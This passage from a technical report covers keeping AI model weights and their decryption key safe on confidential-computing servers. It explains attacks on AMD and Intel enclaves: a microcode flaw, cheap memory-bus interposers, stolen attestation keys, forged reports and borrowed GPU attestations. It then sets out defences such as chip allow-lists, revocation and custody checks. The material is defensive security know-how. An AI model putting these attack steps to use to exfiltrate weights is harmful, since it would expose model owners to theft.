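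Their demonstration changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. To keep the change harmless to correctly written software, the researchers made the instruction also mark the number as invalid. They did not steal data from a confidential virtual machine, but they say in their advisory that an attacker could use the flaw to compromise one protected by SEV-SNP. The attacker would need administrator access to the host, but the design is meant to protect against attackers who have it.

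In the example deployment, a more harmful update could make the random numbers predictable without marking them as invalid. The TEE might then generate a temporary private key that the host could guess. The host could record the key exchange, recover *K* and decrypt the file. The measurement, challenge and signature would all be genuine. The researchers did not test this attack, which is inferred from their demonstration.

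AMD replaced the hash function and updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before anyone can load microcode. It sent the fix to its customers 83 days after Google reported the flaw. In January 2025, about two weeks before the planned announcement, the motherboard maker ASUS briefly mentioned the flaw on a public download page.

Google's advisory listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. AMD added Zen 5 to its own notice on 7 April 2025, nine weeks after the announcement, so moving to Zen 5 would not have avoided the flaw. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes how independent researchers can also use the flaw to load their own microcode on unpatched processors and study how they work.

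A guest can confirm the fix through its attestation. AMD's notice gives a minimum SNP firmware version of 24 for Milan and 23 for the EPYC 9004 series. The minimums for the later Fabricked flaw are higher, so a policy that enforces them should also exclude servers without this fix. Attestation can't help with a flaw or implant that the manufacturer hasn't found.

The owner can only make such an implant harder to use. If the most sensitive models run on hosts that the owner controls, a thief also needs a way into the host, as with unpatched flaws, unless the implant can send *K* out through normal traffic.

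### Comparing hashes and tracing approvals

To check the build, a second team should rebuild the image from the reviewed source on a clean machine, with tools it obtained separately. It then calculates the expected measurement, using the same launch settings because these can also affect the result. This value should match both the one in the key policy and the one in an attestation from the running server. If any of the three differ, the owner should stop releasing *K* to that image until someone can explain why.

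The owner should also trace every approved measurement in the live policy back to its source. For each one, the records should show the exact version of the source, the hash of every library and closed program, the reviewers, the results of the separate rebuilds, and the people who approved it. If nobody can produce these records for a measurement, the owner should remove it from the policy and find out who added it.

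A rehearsal with a dummy key and dummy weights can show whether people follow the process. In one trial, a tester makes a harmless but unauthorized change on the build server, which the independent rebuild should expose. In another, the tester puts a small function in a library's source code to send out the dummy key. The rebuild will reproduce this function, so only a reviewer can catch it. If the image containing this function reaches the approved list, the owner should count how many people signed it and ask each of them what they checked.

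## Physical access to the server

A thief with physical access to the server doesn't have to get malicious code into an approved image. In the example deployment, this thief could be a data-centre technician, a burglar or the provider itself. How much they can take depends on which physical attacks they can carry out, from carrying off a switched-off machine to opening a chip.

| What the thief does | What an ordinary server yields | What a server with a TEE yields |
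|---|---|---|
| Takes a machine that is switched off | Anything its disks hold in plaintext | Ciphertext, and a genuine chip that the key service may still trust |
| Reads the memory modules just after a shutdown | *K* and any weights left in memory | Ciphertext |
| Fits an interposer between a memory module and its socket | *K* and plaintext weights | Ciphertext, from which researchers have recovered keys |
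| Opens the GPU package and probes its memory | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights, unless the GPU encrypts that memory |

### Switched-off machines and leftover memory

Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after they lose power, and longer if chilled. In a cold-boot attack, the thief cuts the power, moves the memory modules to another machine and reads what remains. Full memory encryption counters this attack, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). The processor holds the encryption key and loses it when the power goes off, so the thief gets ciphertext that the thief can't decrypt. Confidential computing closes this route for the server's main memory as long as the key never leaves the processor.

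A stolen server still has the built-in secrets from which it derives its attestation keys, so it can pass attestation when someone switches it back on. The thief can take it to a workshop, start the approved image and request *K*. If the key service releases *K*, the thief can attack the running server without interruption. Protection against the theft of a switched-off server therefore depends on the key service, which must refuse its requests as soon as it goes missing.

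### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

An interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, can record or change the data passing between the module and the processor. The processor encrypts this data, but on both Intel's and AMD's server chips, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding conceals these repeats from the hypervisor but not from an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

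Repeated ciphertexts reveal little about the weights, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and a thief can't guess which of 2<sup>128</sup> possible blocks a ciphertext stands for. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because software often handles them a few bits at a time.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this exposes a key used for digital signatures. The signing program fills a table with 2<sup>*w*</sup> values, then works through a secret number *w* bits at a time, fetching the value that those bits select. If *w* is 4, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit secret takes 64 fetches. A thief who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can recognise which one the program fetched, and each match reveals four more bits of the secret.

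Careful programming doesn't necessarily prevent this. Cryptographic software is often written so that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, which helps against many side channels. But the values it fetches still depend on the secret, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from code written this way in OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library.

Hardware could prevent the repeats by mixing a number that changes with every write into the encryption, as Intel's SGX for personal computers did. But the processor then has to store all these numbers and stop a thief from restoring old ones. At eight bytes for each 64-byte line of memory, the numbers for a terabyte would take up another 125 GB. Server chips dropped this stronger method so that they could encrypt up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB. A large model needs the extra space, so its owner can't simply go back to the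 older design.

Changing the encryption would still leave the memory addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone recording traffic on the memory bus could track which parts of memory a protected program used.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that interposers are cheap. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

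| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Up to $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Keys from SGX, including attestation keys | Access to SGX memory; corruption and replay of encrypted memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD guest |

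Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks at $50 to $1,000. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded an Intel server's encrypted traffic. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that they extracted cryptographic keys directly from this traffic. Intel says the method builds a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values.

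Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also changes the traffic. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), a switch then makes the device redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, where the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or restore an old version of it. On SGX, this gave the researchers unrestricted read and write access to protected memory.

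An earlier attack, BadRAM, broke AMD's protection in 2024 by redirecting memory addresses, using equipment that SecurityWeek says cost $10. Shen and Qin note that the newer interposer evades checks that look for this redirection only at start-up.

TEE.fail matters most for the example deployment because it works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues recorded it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems.

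Their attack also needed control of the host's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, for SGX or TDX, but the equipment could record only one channel. The researchers therefore modified the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel and to run the protected program in small, controlled steps. A technician with no administrator login would struggle to do this at the owner's site. The provider, or anyone who owned a server of the same type, could do it.

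The researchers needed only one signing operation to extract the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. Attestation reported the machine as fully up to date. With the extracted key, they could write a report describing any SGX or TDX program and sign it so that a verifier would accept it.

TEE.fail extracted less from AMD systems than from Intel's. Unmitigated Risk lists it as extracting attestation keys from both, but for AMD the TEE.fail poster reports only OpenSSL signing keys, taken from a confidential virtual machine on Zen 5. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe their use. On AMD systems, the security processor signs attestations, which protects the attestation key from TEE.fail but doesn't protect keys that the guest's own software uses.

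The experiment closest to a theft of *K* targeted Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential programs and whose validators all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract one machine's private key for key exchange, then used that key to obtain the master key without needing an attestation key.

In the example deployment, the temporary private key has the same function, and a thief who recovered it could decrypt a recorded copy of Enc<sub>*p*</sub>(*K*). The exchange that sets up the GPU's session keys might leak in the same way, which would let someone who had recorded the PCIe traffic decrypt the weights. Both possibilities are inferences from the experiment, which did not include stealing a model, but they are reason enough to treat the interposer route as open on the processors tested.

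### A borrowed NVIDIA attestation

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Phala's dstack, software for running applications in TDX. They forged the CPU's attestation and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, an interactive programming notebook and a front end to a language model, passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation while running outside any TEE.

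The borrowed GPU attestation was genuine. Normally, a verifier who trusts the CPU's report can rely on the approved software to have checked the GPU. If that report is false, the approved software may not be running. A key service that checks the two attestations separately would then send *K* to a program running without a protected CPU or GPU.

### Stealing *K* without visiting the data centre

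Forged reports let the thief choose where to carry out the physical attack. The thief can buy an Intel server of a type the key service accepts and extract its attestation key in a private workshop. They then write a report with the approved measurement, a current firmware version, the key service's fresh challenge and their own public key. If the policy also requires GPU evidence, they can use evidence from another machine.

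If the key service accepts any genuine chip, it sends *K* encrypted to the thief's key. The thief decrypts *K* and opens a stolen copy of the file without ever entering the owner's data centre. A login requirement would still stop a thief who has no valid credential, but the weights would then be only as safe as that login, the weakness attestation was supposed to remove.

The same problem affects forgeries made without any hardware attack, such as those Shen and Qin's root secret makes possible on AMD's Milan chips. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Physical attacks make it matter again who runs the chip.

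### The chipmakers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the identifier security teams use to track flaws, so an owner who relies on vulnerability scanners might never learn of the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position and listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

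These exclusions predate the attacks. They make sense if the customer trusts whoever houses the server, but not if the owner is using confidential computing to guard against a possibly hostile provider. RAND's condition that a TEE must resist physical attack therefore remains unmet, and such attacks cost far less than defenders had assumed.

Intel offers a partial defence in fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, a memory setting that adds a cryptographic integrity check. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses. An owner should ask for it, but shouldn't expect it to stop an interposer that only records, because it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

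A firmware update can't correct the encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that microcode cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Sakurai (September 2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. Intel has since concentrated on letting customers find out who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format for a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not yet a standard.

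### Releasing *K* only to registered chips

The owner can stop the workshop attack by giving the key service a list of permitted chips. Each chip has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report on AMD and in the manufacturer's certificate accompanying the report on Intel. After checking the attestation, the key service compares the identifier with the list.

A thief who steals an attestation key can't choose a different identifier, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, as Sakurai explains. A report forged with a key from the thief's own server therefore still identifies that server. The list closes the route for a thief who has no access to a listed machine, provided that nobody can forge the manufacturer's certificates or add a chip to the list.

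For a single server, the list is one line in the key policy. Larger fleets need a way to sign and withdraw entries. Several schemes provide this, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
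| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs its own signing key | The verifier must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a Trusted Platform Module | Relies on a second security component |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration is slow and costly |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for each chip's identifier and can revoke it without waiting for the manufacturer. Sakurai measured an extra 5.2 milliseconds per check on TDX, which is negligible for a key that the server requests only at start-up. The tests covered Intel's and AMD's attestations and an emulated version of Arm's.

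Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which compares the TEE's measurements with those from the platform's Trusted Platform Module. The cloud provider certifies that module, so a match indicates that the virtual machine is running on the provider's hardware. They built the system for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the updatable measurement registers that the comparison needs.

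A list of individual chips is hard to maintain in a public cloud, because the provider may start a virtual machine on any suitable host and replaces broken servers without asking. An owner who keeps such a list may need to reserve particular machines and approve each replacement, perhaps at night while the service is down. Accepting all of the provider's machines avoids this work, but it lets a thief use any of them, at any site. For a valuable model on one server, the narrower list is worth the extra work.

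### A thief inside a registered site

A list of chips does not prevent attacks on the listed machines. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. *Proof of Cloud* also assumes that the provider's physical security holds, on the grounds that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

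That argument is somewhat convincing for a company protecting its business, but less so for a technician who takes a bribe or a provider under pressure from a government. It also assumes that customers would find out, but neither the guest nor the attestation would reveal an interposer that only records. A list of the provider's chips is therefore of little use to an owner who doesn't trust the provider.

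On Intel servers, a thief may need physical access only once. After extracting a listed machine's key, they can remove the interposer, restore the server and forge that machine's reports from anywhere. The forged reports will carry an identifier that is on the list because the key came from a listed chip.

Firmware updates limit how long a stolen attestation key is useful. Sakurai notes that these keys change with each update to the trusted computing base, so raising the minimum version in the policy should make an older stolen key useless. A thief who still has physical access to the server can extract the new key, because the update doesn't change the memory encryption.

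Fitting an interposer gives the owner one chance to detect the attack. On an ordinary server, someone has to switch the machine off to remove a memory module, which ends the confidential virtual machine and wipes its memory key. To capture *K*, the thief must have the interposer in place when the server next receives *K*. If the owner keeps the key service offline between planned starts, an unplanned restart will not release *K*, and staff can inspect the machine before each planned release.

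This precaution doesn't protect an Intel attestation key, because the thief can extract that key when *K* isn't present. The thief would still have to wait until the key service was online to send the forged request, which might then show up as a second release to the same server. The key service should refuse that second release until someone has explained it.

The most reliable way to limit this route is to keep the server in a room that the owner controls, with few people allowed in and nobody allowed in alone. The route is then open only to people with access to that room, rather than to anyone who can buy a suitable chip.

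### Are the weights in GPU memory encrypted?

An interposer on the server's memory modules doesn't reach the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, where the weights remain in use for weeks or months. *CloakLM* claims that confidential mode controls access to that memory but doesn't encrypt it. It cites Gu and colleagues, who examined an H100, a Hopper GPU, so the claim has better support for Hopper than for Blackwell.

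NVIDIA's reference to "memory-encrypted" workloads doesn't establish that HBM is encrypted, because it could mean the confidential virtual machine's CPU memory, which the processor certainly encrypts. An owner should assume that HBM holds plaintext on both generations unless NVIDIA specifies HBM encryption for the exact GPU in use, since being wrong would only make the owner too careful.

Plaintext in HBM is still much harder to reach than plaintext in a memory module would be. Memory modules plug into sockets so that people can remove them, and all three interposer attacks depended on that. HBM chips sit beside the GPU's processor inside one sealed package, and more than a thousand microscopic data wires connect each stack to the processor. A thief would have to open the package and make contact with those wires without stopping the GPU, because the memory loses its contents when it loses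 power.

*CloakLM* warns that hardware probing could recover plaintext weights but doesn't demonstrate it. Its experiments instead copied GPU memory through a modified driver. Confidential computing leaves HBM probing open in principle, but a thief who can fit an interposer would find *K* a far easier target.

If the accelerator obtained *K* directly from the key service, the CPU's memory modules would never hold *K* or plaintext weights, and the thief would have to attack the accelerator's package.

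### What shuffling the memory layout adds

Besides shuffling the order in which layers load, *CloakLM* scatters their contents across the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages, so a thief who copies the raw bytes can't easily tell where each layer begins. The program still finds the data through the GPU's address tables.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shuffling cut the share of address ranges that stayed in unbroken stretches from 91 to 2 per cent. The researchers tried to rebuild models from memory copies by testing different orders until one produced a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unshuffled model in about eight hours. With shuffling, the same method failed in that time even on 64 MB. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model when done at most once every 1,000 steps.

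The paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It assumes a trusted host and does not defend against anyone who can read the address tables. A complete copy of a GPU's memory might include those tables, which would let the thief undo the shuffle.

A thief without the tables would still have real weights, in their original order within each page. Each GPU in the example deployment holds about 60,000 pages, too many to try every arrangement, but a thief could look for pages with similar statistics, or compare a private fine-tune with the published model it came from. The experiments tested neither approach, and they used L40S GPUs rather than the Hopper or Blackwell systems that the example would need. Shuffling adds little overhead to confidential mode, but an owner shouldn't rely on it to protect the weights if GPU memory is copied.

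### Seals, chip lists and revocation

Custody starts when the server arrives. The owner's staff, or a party they trust, should record the identifiers of the CPUs and GPUs and the serial number of every memory module, and photograph the open machine. Someone could have extracted the attestation key or fitted an implant before delivery, so the owner should reset the machine's attestation secrets, where the platform allows it, before adding the machine to the list. Sakurai mentions Intel's SGX Factory Reset as one way to do this. Spare memory modules need the same custody, because a thief could use a repair as an excuse to open the server.

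Numbered seals and a sensor on the server's case can show that somebody opened it, but they don't prevent the attack. A skilled thief may also be able to replace a seal, so staff should compare the memory sockets with the photographs before each planned start. To test whether staff would notice a change, the owner can have a colleague fit a harmless spacer under one memory module in a machine that holds only dummy weights. If staff miss the spacer, they would probably miss an interposer too.

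Three requests for a dummy key will test the list of chips:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The approved image on a genuine server that is not on the list | Refused |
| A listed server with an attestation from a GPU in another machine | Refused |
| A listed server with its own GPUs | Released |

An owner can make the first request from a confidential virtual machine rented from another provider. If the request succeeds, anyone who extracts a key from a chip they bought can obtain *K*. The second request tests whether the policy lists GPUs as well as CPUs and ties them to the same server.

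The owner also needs to be able to take a chip off the list quickly when a machine disappears, a seal is broken or a server shuts down without explanation. The plan should name who can make that decision at any hour. It should also include a second listed server, because staff will hesitate to revoke the only machine that keeps the service running. A machine due for sale or off-site repair should come off the list before it leaves the building.

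Revocation works only if the key service checks the current revocation list. In TEE Anchor, checking for revoked certificates is optional, so a verifier that skips the check or uses an old copy of the list will keep accepting the chip. The owner should revoke a test machine, immediately request the dummy key from that machine, and measure how long the key service takes to refuse. If the real machine has already received *K*, the owner has to respond as they would to any other release that a thief may have captured.
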